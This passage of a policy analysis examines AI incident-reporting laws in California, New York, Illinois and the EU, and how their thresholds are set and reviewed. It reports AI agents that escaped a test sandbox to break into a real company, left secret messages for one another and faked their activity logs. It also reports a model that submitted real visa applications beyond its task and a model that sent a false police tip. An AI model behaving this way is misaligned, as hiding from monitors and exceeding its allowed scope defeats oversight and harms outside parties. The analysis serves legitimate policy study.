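State officials said OpenAI did not have to report the event. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether anything had been submitted through the state's reporting portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the event fell outside the state's disclosure rules. OpenAI's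 request that California amend SB 53 suggests the company read the law the same way.

Snow did not explain which part of the definition the event failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange, although it is the only category that does not require harm.

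The rest of this analysis is a reading of the statute, not an official position. It assumes that at least one of the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The theft and loss-of-control categories do not apply because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The known damage was also far below $1 billion, so the event does not fit the catastrophic-risk category on the narrow reading. The remaining category is deception, which has three conditions.

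SB 53's evaluation exception probably does not apply, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack within a controlled environment and was not, to their knowledge, trying to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

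The evidence of deception became stronger over the summer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation. They found that the AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs misleads the people who use them to monitor the model, which is close to the category's central case.

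The remaining condition is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because the event did limited financial harm and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat. The acts also set no baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is the developer's most recent risk assessment, the case for reporting is fairly strong. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack. A developer that had thought its models unlikely to coordinate, falsify records and break into a real company would have to raise its estimate of the risk they pose. Fortune (2026) reported that, less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. That judgment was about a model's abilities, not this event,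 but it makes the link to much larger harm more plausible.

The state's position was therefore defensible on the facts public in July, but by the end of August there was a serious argument that OpenAI had to report the event. If OpenAI already knew about the faked logs when it disclosed the event on July 21, its 15 days to report would have ended by August 5, before Snow testified. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, and his findings may provide a more detailed official view.

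The deception category might have led to a report to the state before the agents broke into another company, if they were already deceiving OpenAI's monitors. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The public evidence does not establish whether the agents were deceiving the monitors then.

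A report would have told the state little. California's reporting form must include the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether earlier incidents had given warning, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

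Voluntary disclosure is also limited, because the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to an 18-day period, from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards and response had worked.

Newsom's administration now wants a longer list of reportable events. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom asked agencies in a September executive order how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November press release, recommends expanding incident reporting.

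### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that someone had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake and that the models had acted as if they were still in an exercise. She said the incident had not affected customer data. Snow said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made their disclosures voluntarily rather than because of a reporting obligation.

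On the facts Guru gave, he was right about Anthropic's three cases. They caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. A model that mistakes a real network for a practice one is not deceiving its developer, so the deception category does not apply either.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions on real websites. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

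The same disclosure included a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but this was not a finding that the company had broken a reporting law.

Neither event appears to be reportable under the definition. The false tip may fail the first question, because Haiku models are Anthropic's smaller ones and may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Even if the model took more, the deception category covers only deception of the developer, and the tip misled the police. The visa applications reached the wrong website, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests the model hid this from Anthropic. Neither event hurt anyone or clearly pointed to a catastrophe.

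A false tip can be worth reporting even if it causes no harm, because police could have acted on it, and the same failure could lead to a false emergency call or a false accusation against a real person. If police arrested an innocent person without physically hurting them, the event would still fall outside the definition, because a wrongful arrest is neither a death nor a bodily injury.

The list has a similar gap for deliberate misuse. Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model to spy on about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic investigated the campaign in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The group did not steal the model's weights, and the model was following its users' instructions, so Anthropic would probably not have to report the same campaign today unless someone died or was injured or the damage was catastrophic.

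### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

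One death is enough, and the definition has no equivalent of the $1 billion threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the act, turns this into four deadlines:

| What the model led to | Initial report due |
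|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider that only suspects its model caused the harm must still report if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be correct. While the incident continues, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California allows a developer to amend its report but does not require any follow-up.

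The Code would treat several of the earlier examples differently. The February theft of weights would be reportable within five days, although nobody would die until September. The $900 million escape and an AI-assisted fraud that cost its victims $50 million, which is a twentieth of the American threshold, would both probably be reportable within 15 days as serious harm to property.

The Hugging Face event looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days, but there are two reasons to doubt that the requirement applies. First, the act's own definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a provider could argue that a breach counts only if it causes one of the listed harms. Second, the act mainly governs models on the EU market, and one of the OpenAI models was unreleased. The false police tip would be reportable only if it caused serious harm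 or violated someone's fundamental rights, and it probably did neither, since the police website marked it as spam.

The duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face event. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must still report serious incidents, but the Code's fixed deadlines do not apply to it.

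Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, US federal officials might also learn from European reports about an incident that no state law required an American company to report.

### Whether a wider definition would flood the agency

The main objection to a longer list is that the state would receive too many reports to find the important ones. Bommasani and colleagues warned of this in their advice to California, and the concern is reasonable for an emergency agency with many other duties. Aviation is a useful test because it has collected near-miss reports for half a century.

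In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn TWA's.

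The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report errors and dangerous situations. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. Accidents and crimes do not get this protection.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million so far. Expert analysts screen each one, alert the people who can fix urgent hazards, and publish a searchable database. Reports that look trivial individually can reveal a pattern. For example, analysts found that crews repeatedly confused clearances to 10,000 feet with clearances to 11,000 feet. A single mix-up may harm nobody, but 1,000 feet is the standard vertical gap between aircraft, so the mistake can eliminate that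 gap.

This experience shows that an agency can handle many near-miss reports if it has enough expert staff and a good way of sorting them. It does not show how often errors happen, because people choose whether to report them. It also does not show that a compulsory system would work as well. People report to NASA partly because it is not the regulator and cannot punish them, whereas a developer reporting to Illinois must also report to the attorney general, who can sue it.

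A wider definition of an AI incident would probably produce far fewer reports than aviation does. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 test logs, or about one in 47,000. If ten developers each ran a million similar tests a year and had break-ins at the same rate, they would file about 210 reports a year, fewer than NASA receives on an average day. The true rate could be very different, and the estimate leaves out use by customers. But the Governor's press release refers to only "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

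The objection is stronger against a definition that covers every unauthorized action. If one test in a thousand included a minor breach of instructions, the same ten developers would file 10,000 reports a year. Most would concern small faults, and California would need something like NASA's screening staff to find the few that mattered. A definition limited to break-ins at outside organizations, stolen weights and deception of the developer would avoid most of this burden. Reporting these events would also take little effort at first, because the state's form requires little information.

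Unclear wording may be a bigger obstacle than volume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. California avoided that delay by putting its definition in the statute, but terms such as "loss of control" and "materially increased" remain open to dispute. Replacing them with equally vague terms would not make a developer's decision much easier.

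### What California has received

California has not yet published the number of incident reports it has received. Snow did not give a number when Bauer-Kahan asked him in August, and she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state has received none, it could be because no reportable incident has occurred, because developers read the definition narrowly, or because they have missed or concealed incidents. Snow said that his office had briefed developers after the summer's events on their reporting obligations and planned further meetings.

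Members of the public can also report incidents, which should help when a developer stays silent, but a victim often does not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

The office must send the Legislature and the governor a report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first official figures, on January 1, 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the deadline but no filed report yet. The office must anonymize and aggregate the information, which will be difficult if there are only one or two incidents to describe. The report also covers only critical safety incidents,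 so the most prominent AI incident of the year, the Hugging Face event, may not appear in it if the office still holds that it didn't qualify. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

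## Changing the definitions: who may do it and how long it takes

California's first official review of who SB 53 covers is due by January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions behind the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, but only the Legislature can change them. New York and Illinois also leave their thresholds to lawmakers. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new law.

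### California's yearly review

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the part of SB 53 that requires the department to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether and how to update three definitions. The department then sends a report to the Legislature and has no further role. The section does not require the Legislature to hold a hearing, vote on the recommendations or explain why it rejected them, and the old numbers stay in force unless lawmakers change them.

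The section sets a goal for each definition:

| Definition | Whom it should cover |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | Well-resourced frontier developers |

The second goal is relevant to the dispute over fine-tuning. It gives the department a reason to recommend exempting a travel company that adapts someone else's model to answer customers' questions, since such a company is plainly not at the frontier.

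The first goal is harder to reconcile with safety, because the frontier moves. When competitors train much larger models, an older model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. A department that took the goal literally would recommend raising the compute threshold as training compute grew. Orrick expects something like this, and presents the review as a response to "scope creep", in which more and more models pass a threshold meant for a few. But the Legislature acknowledged, in finding (n) of AGORA's copy of the act, that models behind the frontier may become dangerous. The department could raise that concern, since it must consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but none of its three goals mentions danger.

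The Legislature is free to ignore the review's report, so *From veto to victory*, a summary of the act by the law firm BCLP, goes too far in saying that the review "ensures the regulation stays current".

The review also leaves out two important definitions, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". No one in California has to reconsider regularly whether 50 people or $1 billion is the right threshold for harm, or whether a stolen model should be reportable before someone gets hurt. The Office of Emergency Services' yearly report on incidents and the attorney general's similar report on employees' warnings contain only anonymized totals, and neither office has to recommend changes to the law.

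### Five considerations that conflict

The department must take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether people can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will apply to them.
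4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can check the answer.

The third consideration conflicts with any threshold based on what models can do. A score on a test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would track the danger much more closely than compute does, but a developer would have to start training without knowing whether the law would apply.

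The fifth consideration favors the test score, at least for released models. Outsiders can test a model they have access to, but they usually cannot see how much compute its developer used, as Epoch AI's conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5 illustrate. However, a developer can easily predict how much compute it will use, while test scores are hard to predict. Neither measure helps outsiders much when a company keeps a model for its own use.

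Simplicity can conflict with accuracy. For example, counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total would close a gap, but that compute would be hard to trace. Sometimes, though, an extra rule can make the law easier to follow. Exempting companies that do only a small amount of fine-tuning would make the law slightly longer, but the travel company would no longer have to consider how much compute the original developer had used.

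International standards differ. South Korea uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU uses 10^25. Adopting the EU's threshold would cover dozens of models, many of them well behind the leaders, which conflicts with the goal of targeting frontier models.

The duty to align with federal law constrains the department more than any other item on the list. Congress has not enacted a definition of a frontier model. If it adopted a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend that number unless it conflicted with SB 53's purposes. If the Legislature agreed, a developer using 5 × 10^26 operations could then lose its California duties because of a threshold Congress chose for different reasons.

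The section does not rank the five considerations. Three of them, predictability, simplicity and verifiability, are about how easy a definition is to apply, and none addresses how dangerous models below the threshold have become. A department that follows the list closely will probably keep compute and revenue as its measures and, at most, recommend different numbers.

### The first review so far

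The California Department of Technology set up a web form with a field for each of the three definitions and one for other comments. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organization. The department promised to review only input that arrived through the form before June 1, 2026. It also started a mailing list and announced sessions to explain how to submit input, not to debate the definitions.

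Respondents were told not to include confidential or proprietary information on the form. This limits what the department can learn from the responses, because the most useful evidence for setting a compute threshold is how much compute developers use, and many keep that secret. Unless developers provide this information another way, the department must rely on outside estimates, which are least helpful for models close to the threshold.

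Public input closed seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so no response could have discussed it. The department can still consider the break-in, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence. But the review does not cover changes to the incident definition, and the break-in's lessons for the compute and revenue thresholds are less obvious.

As of early December 2026, neither the responses nor any recommendation appears to be public. The department reserved the right to publish the responses with respondents' names, but did not promise to. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a report due every January 1 from 2027 to 2039, with space for a filing date and a link. The August 2026 copy, made months before the first deadline, shows nothing filed.

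Singer and colleagues include the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". If they are right, a recommendation in the first report to keep 10^26 would make that threshold harder to challenge later, even though the recommendation has no legal force.

### The rulemaking power that SB 53 lost

California's advisers recommended in the March 2025 draft of the California Report that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification" (quoted by BCLP). The Institute for Law & AI supported this in its comments on the draft (LawAI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). It warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, and said that distillation and more efficient algorithms could make a compute threshold obsolete.

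The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have put this advice into practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have defined a "large developer" until January 1, 2027 as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. From that date, the attorney general could have replaced the definition by regulation and updated it every year. If the attorney general did nothing, the original definition would have continued.

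The attorney general would have weighed nearly the same five considerations that the Department of Technology weighs now, but would not have had to align with federal definitions. These considerations emphasize predictability, which makes more sense for regulations that bind companies as soon as they take effect than for nonbinding recommendations.

The power applied only to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources, or those significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal. It could not add those developers to the definition without a new law.

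Some of the earlier examples would have had different results. The laboratory with $2 billion from investors and $10 million in revenue is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, so a regulation could probably have imposed the full duties on it in 2027. An open-weight developer a year behind the leaders, whose model was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, might have counted as significantly behind the frontier. It would then have stayed exempt however dangerous its model became, unless the Legislature acted. The attorney general also had no power to change the severity threshold or the list of incidents.

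The power had been removed by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but gave no more specific reason.

Under the July design, the attorney general would have decided whom the law covered and been the only official who could sue under it. It was reasonable to object to one office holding both roles, but lawmakers could have solved that problem by giving the power to decide coverage to another agency. Instead, they moved the review to the Department of Technology and removed that power from the bill.

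SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, separated the power to update the definition of a covered model from the power to sue. In one version, archived as LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued regulations every year from 2027 to update the definition. A version summarized in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* required approval from a Board of Frontier Models and left lawsuits to the attorney general. In two years, California went from a bill that required an agency to update the threshold, to a bill that permitted an official to update it, to a law that provides only for advice on updating it.

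### New York and Illinois

| State | Who writes the review | What it covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | Three coverage definitions | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | The whole RAISE Act | January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general | The whole act | January 1, 2029 |

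The reviews in New York and Illinois start later than California's but cover more of the law. Each state's yearly report must include recommended updates to the law, "if any", so officials can propose changing the $1 billion figure, the single-incident rule or the list of reportable events. They can also make no recommendations, whereas California's department must recommend whether to change its three definitions.

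In New York and Illinois, the body that writes the review also receives the incident reports and in-house risk summaries, so its reviewers would know at once if ten developers reported that their models had deceived them. California sends these documents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 does not make clear whether the Department of Technology's reviewers would qualify.

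New York's law also authorizes its office to make "rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed" (section 1429, New York State Senate text). The office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

A rule under section 1429 almost certainly could not change 10^26 to 10^25, or $500 million to $100 million. Both thresholds are in the statute's definitions, and the power to implement a statute does not normally include the power to rewrite it. California's July draft expressly authorized the attorney general to redefine a large developer, but section 1429 has no equivalent. The yearly report also supports this reading, because the office would have little need to recommend changes to lawmakers if it could make them alone. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an indoor smoking rule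 because the public health agency that issued it had made policy that belonged to the legislature.

Without changing those numbers, the office could probably still issue a rule that settles whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the original developer's compute, or that explains what "loss of control" means. It could also require large developers to report their training compute, which would give the state better evidence for its own review.

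Near misses are a harder case. Suppose the office wanted covered developers to report every time a model broke out of a test environment, even if nobody got hurt. It could not call such an event a critical safety incident, because the statute defines that term, but it could try to require the reports separately, as extra information that helps safety. A developer might object that the Legislature deliberately chose a closed list, or that section 1429 only lets the office "consider" such requirements. The office would have a decent argument, since the section's examples include information about what happened after an incident. No such rule could apply to a developer below the compute threshold.

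The text of Illinois SB 315 has no general rulemaking clause like New York's, although the agency may have some powers under other laws. The bill does require the agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict on incident reporting and requires equivalent independent audits. A developer that follows a designated standard complies with the whole Illinois act, while the similar clauses in California and New York apply only to incident reporting. Federal officials could therefore change what developers must do in Illinois, but they could not use designation to extend the act to developers that its definitions exclude.

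Illinois lawmakers also considered California's model. SB 3312, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have had the state's Department of Innovation and Technology review the definitions and standards. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the bill in February 2026. On May 22, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next. SB 315 became law instead.

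### The European Commission's power

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists developments that could make this necessary, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This addresses the efficiency problem directly, while California's section refers only to "technological developments".

The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified details of an EU law. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without either having to approve it.

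The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but does not appear to have used it, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission may feel less pressure to lower the threshold because it can individually designate dangerous models that fall below it. Still, more than two years without a change suggests that an easier procedure does not by itself keep a threshold up to date.

### How old the evidence will be

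A new California law normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes. In 2026, lawmakers had until August 31 to pass bills and Newsom had until September 30 to act on them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Even if the Legislature accepts the first recommendations promptly, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Date | Time since public input closed |
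|---|---|---|
| Department stops taking input | June 1, 2026 | 0 |
| Report due | January 1, 2027 | 7 months |
| Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it | Autumn 2027 | About 16 months |
| New definition takes effect | January 1, 2028 | 19 months |
| Next yearly change could take effect | January 1, 2029 | 31 months |

The public evidence behind the new definition would be 19 months old when the definition took effect and 31 months old before another routine change could replace it. The department and lawmakers can consider newer evidence during the process, but each later adjustment reopens debate over a number that companies and legislators have already argued about.

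The published rates of algorithmic progress suggest how much can change in that time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *m* months a developer needs 10^26 ÷ *r*^(*m*/12) operations to match a model that needed 10^26 at the start. At Tadepalli's central rate of 2.5, the divisor after 19 months is 2.5^(19/12), or about 4.3.

The table compares 19 months with 7 months, the shortest delay possible if the attorney general had kept the rulemaking power and issued a regulation on January 1, 2027.

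| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 7 months | Compute needed after 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | 7.9 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

At the slowest rate, the threshold is wrong by a factor of about 1.9 after the 19-month delay. That is within the usual error of outside estimates of training compute, so a faster procedure would help little. At the fastest rate, the threshold is wrong by a factor of about 650 after 19 months, and even a threshold set by regulation would be wrong by a factor of 11 on the day it took effect. Rulemaking power would help most at rates in between. At the central rate, it would cut the error from a factor of 4.3 to a factor of 1.7.

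Suppose the department concluded in June 2026 that every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations should be covered. At the central rate, a developer could train a more capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations in January 2028 and have no obligations under the brand-new definition.

A department that wanted to cover only the largest models would instead need to raise the threshold. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 13 times larger after 19 months, and a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 to keep the same position relative to them. To keep covering the same ability at the central rate, it would have to fall to 2.3 × 10^25. The two targets differ by a factor of about 55, so lawmakers who updated the number without deciding what it was for could easily make it worse. The higher target is less certain, because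 growth in the largest runs may have become less regular.

The department could offset the delay by recommending the number it expects to be right in 2028. It would need no new powers to do this, but it would need a forecast, and the published rates imply correction factors from 1.9 to 650.

A regulation would also have taken time, because California agencies must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment and then submit the rule for legal review. The EU's procedure falls in between. If the Commission also took seven months to turn public input into a decision, the objection period would bring the total to between 10 and 13 months.

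### A faster review in 2026

California has already sought changes outside its yearly review. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days, until November 16, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The governor's office released the agency's report two days after the deadline.

The order covered some of what the yearly review leaves out. Its list of topics to consider included a wider definition of a critical safety incident, verification of developers' safety documents by independent experts, placing outside auditors in large developers' laboratories, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang noted that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The list left out the compute and revenue thresholds, which the Department of Technology's review covers. It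 also left out the definition of catastrophic risk, which that review does not cover either, although the order allowed the agency to go beyond its list.

The recommendations may still affect coverage. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would cover developers that train models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that SB 53's thresholds exempt. The summary does not explain how such standards would fit with the existing thresholds. If lawmakers adopted them, the Department of Technology's advice on who counts as a frontier developer might matter much less.

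This review was quick because a governor wanted it after a series of alarming incidents. Its report came out about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, but a process that starts only after such incidents works like a danger trigger. The report also made only recommendations, and it came out after lawmakers had finished their session on August 31.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would still take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Legislature can avoid that wait by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. If Becerra signed one at the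 end of March 2027, a wider definition of an incident would apply about eight months after the disclosure.

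## How periodic review of fixed thresholds has worked in other fields

US officials had to update fixed legal thresholds for fast computers, air pollution, banks and company mergers long before anyone regulated AI. Their experience gives some idea of what a review like California's can achieve. The outcomes depended on who could change the threshold, whether a missed deadline had consequences, whether the change was automatic, and whether officials could replace the measure or only change the number.

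### Export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent also concerned computing. In the 1990s, the US government required a license to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials wanted to keep machines that could help design nuclear weapons away from countries such as China and Russia without costing American manufacturers ordinary sales.

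Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and notes that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004. The table's figures from 1996 onward are the limits for civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries. Military buyers had a lower limit until 2000.

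| Date | License required above (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, or about double each year. It could rise this fast because the president could raise it without a new law.

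Congress slowed the process down with a 1997 law that required the president to justify each increase in a report on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The law also imposed a waiting period, which delayed part of the August 2000 increase, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). That part took effect in February 2001, a month after President Clinton announced the next increase.

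The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found the president's reports inadequate. *Export Controls* (2000) reported that the administration discussed 22 military uses for the August 2000 increase, although the study it relied on listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration predicted that servers of about that speed would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies. *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making them by May. The prediction came from the computer industry, and senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a formal assessment of foreign supply.

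The Commerce Department replied that the administration had reviewed the matter thoroughly. But the next report, in 2006, also did not fully address the three subjects, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The increases took effect anyway. California's Department of Technology could make a similar mistake if it recommended a threshold for 2028 based on developers' own forecasts.

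By 2000, buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. Some clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and GAO called the control system ineffective. The State Department later cited clusters to defend the 190,000 MTOPS limit, arguing that fast computing could no longer be controlled. GAO disagreed, because clusters were hard to operate and a Defense Department analysis had found them less capable than a single fast machine. Both of GAO's positions are reasonable, since a limit that skilled engineers can evade may still hinder less skilled ones.

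Raising the threshold did not fix the flaws in MTOPS itself, which depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly a computer could retrieve data from memory or move it between processors. In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments found MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that MTOPS could be replaced only by changing the law. Officials nevertheless replaced it by regulation in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on a new measure.

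The new measure, weighted teraflops (WT), counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors (a specialized design used in some supercomputers) and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a vector machine performing one trillion of these calculations a second scored 0.9 and needed a license, while an ordinary cluster of the same speed scored 0.3 and did not. Changing the limit on the old measure, MTOPS, could not have drawn this distinction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS did not adequately separate the two kinds of machine, although vector systems mattered far more to national security.

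While making the switch, the bureau found a related limit of 500 MTOPS that earlier updates had "repeatedly overlooked". Another control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip. Thresholds outside the main review are easy to forget, and California's review does not cover the 50-person and $1 billion harm thresholds.

Updates later became more routine. Wassenaar members revise their list every year, and the United States then changes its own rules. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) includes one such increase. The United States raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT in March 2023 because ordinary business servers were about to exceed it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members had left room for a few years' growth, but the increase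 did not take effect until 15 months after they agreed on it.

The bureau revised its limits on AI chips faster than it replaced MTOPS, which took more than ten years from the 1995 study. It introduced the chip limits in October 2022, and a rule rewriting the technical criteria took effect 13 months later, in November 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just outside the original limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had put the first version into force while still inviting comments, partly so that it could correct unintended effects later.

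### Air-quality standards

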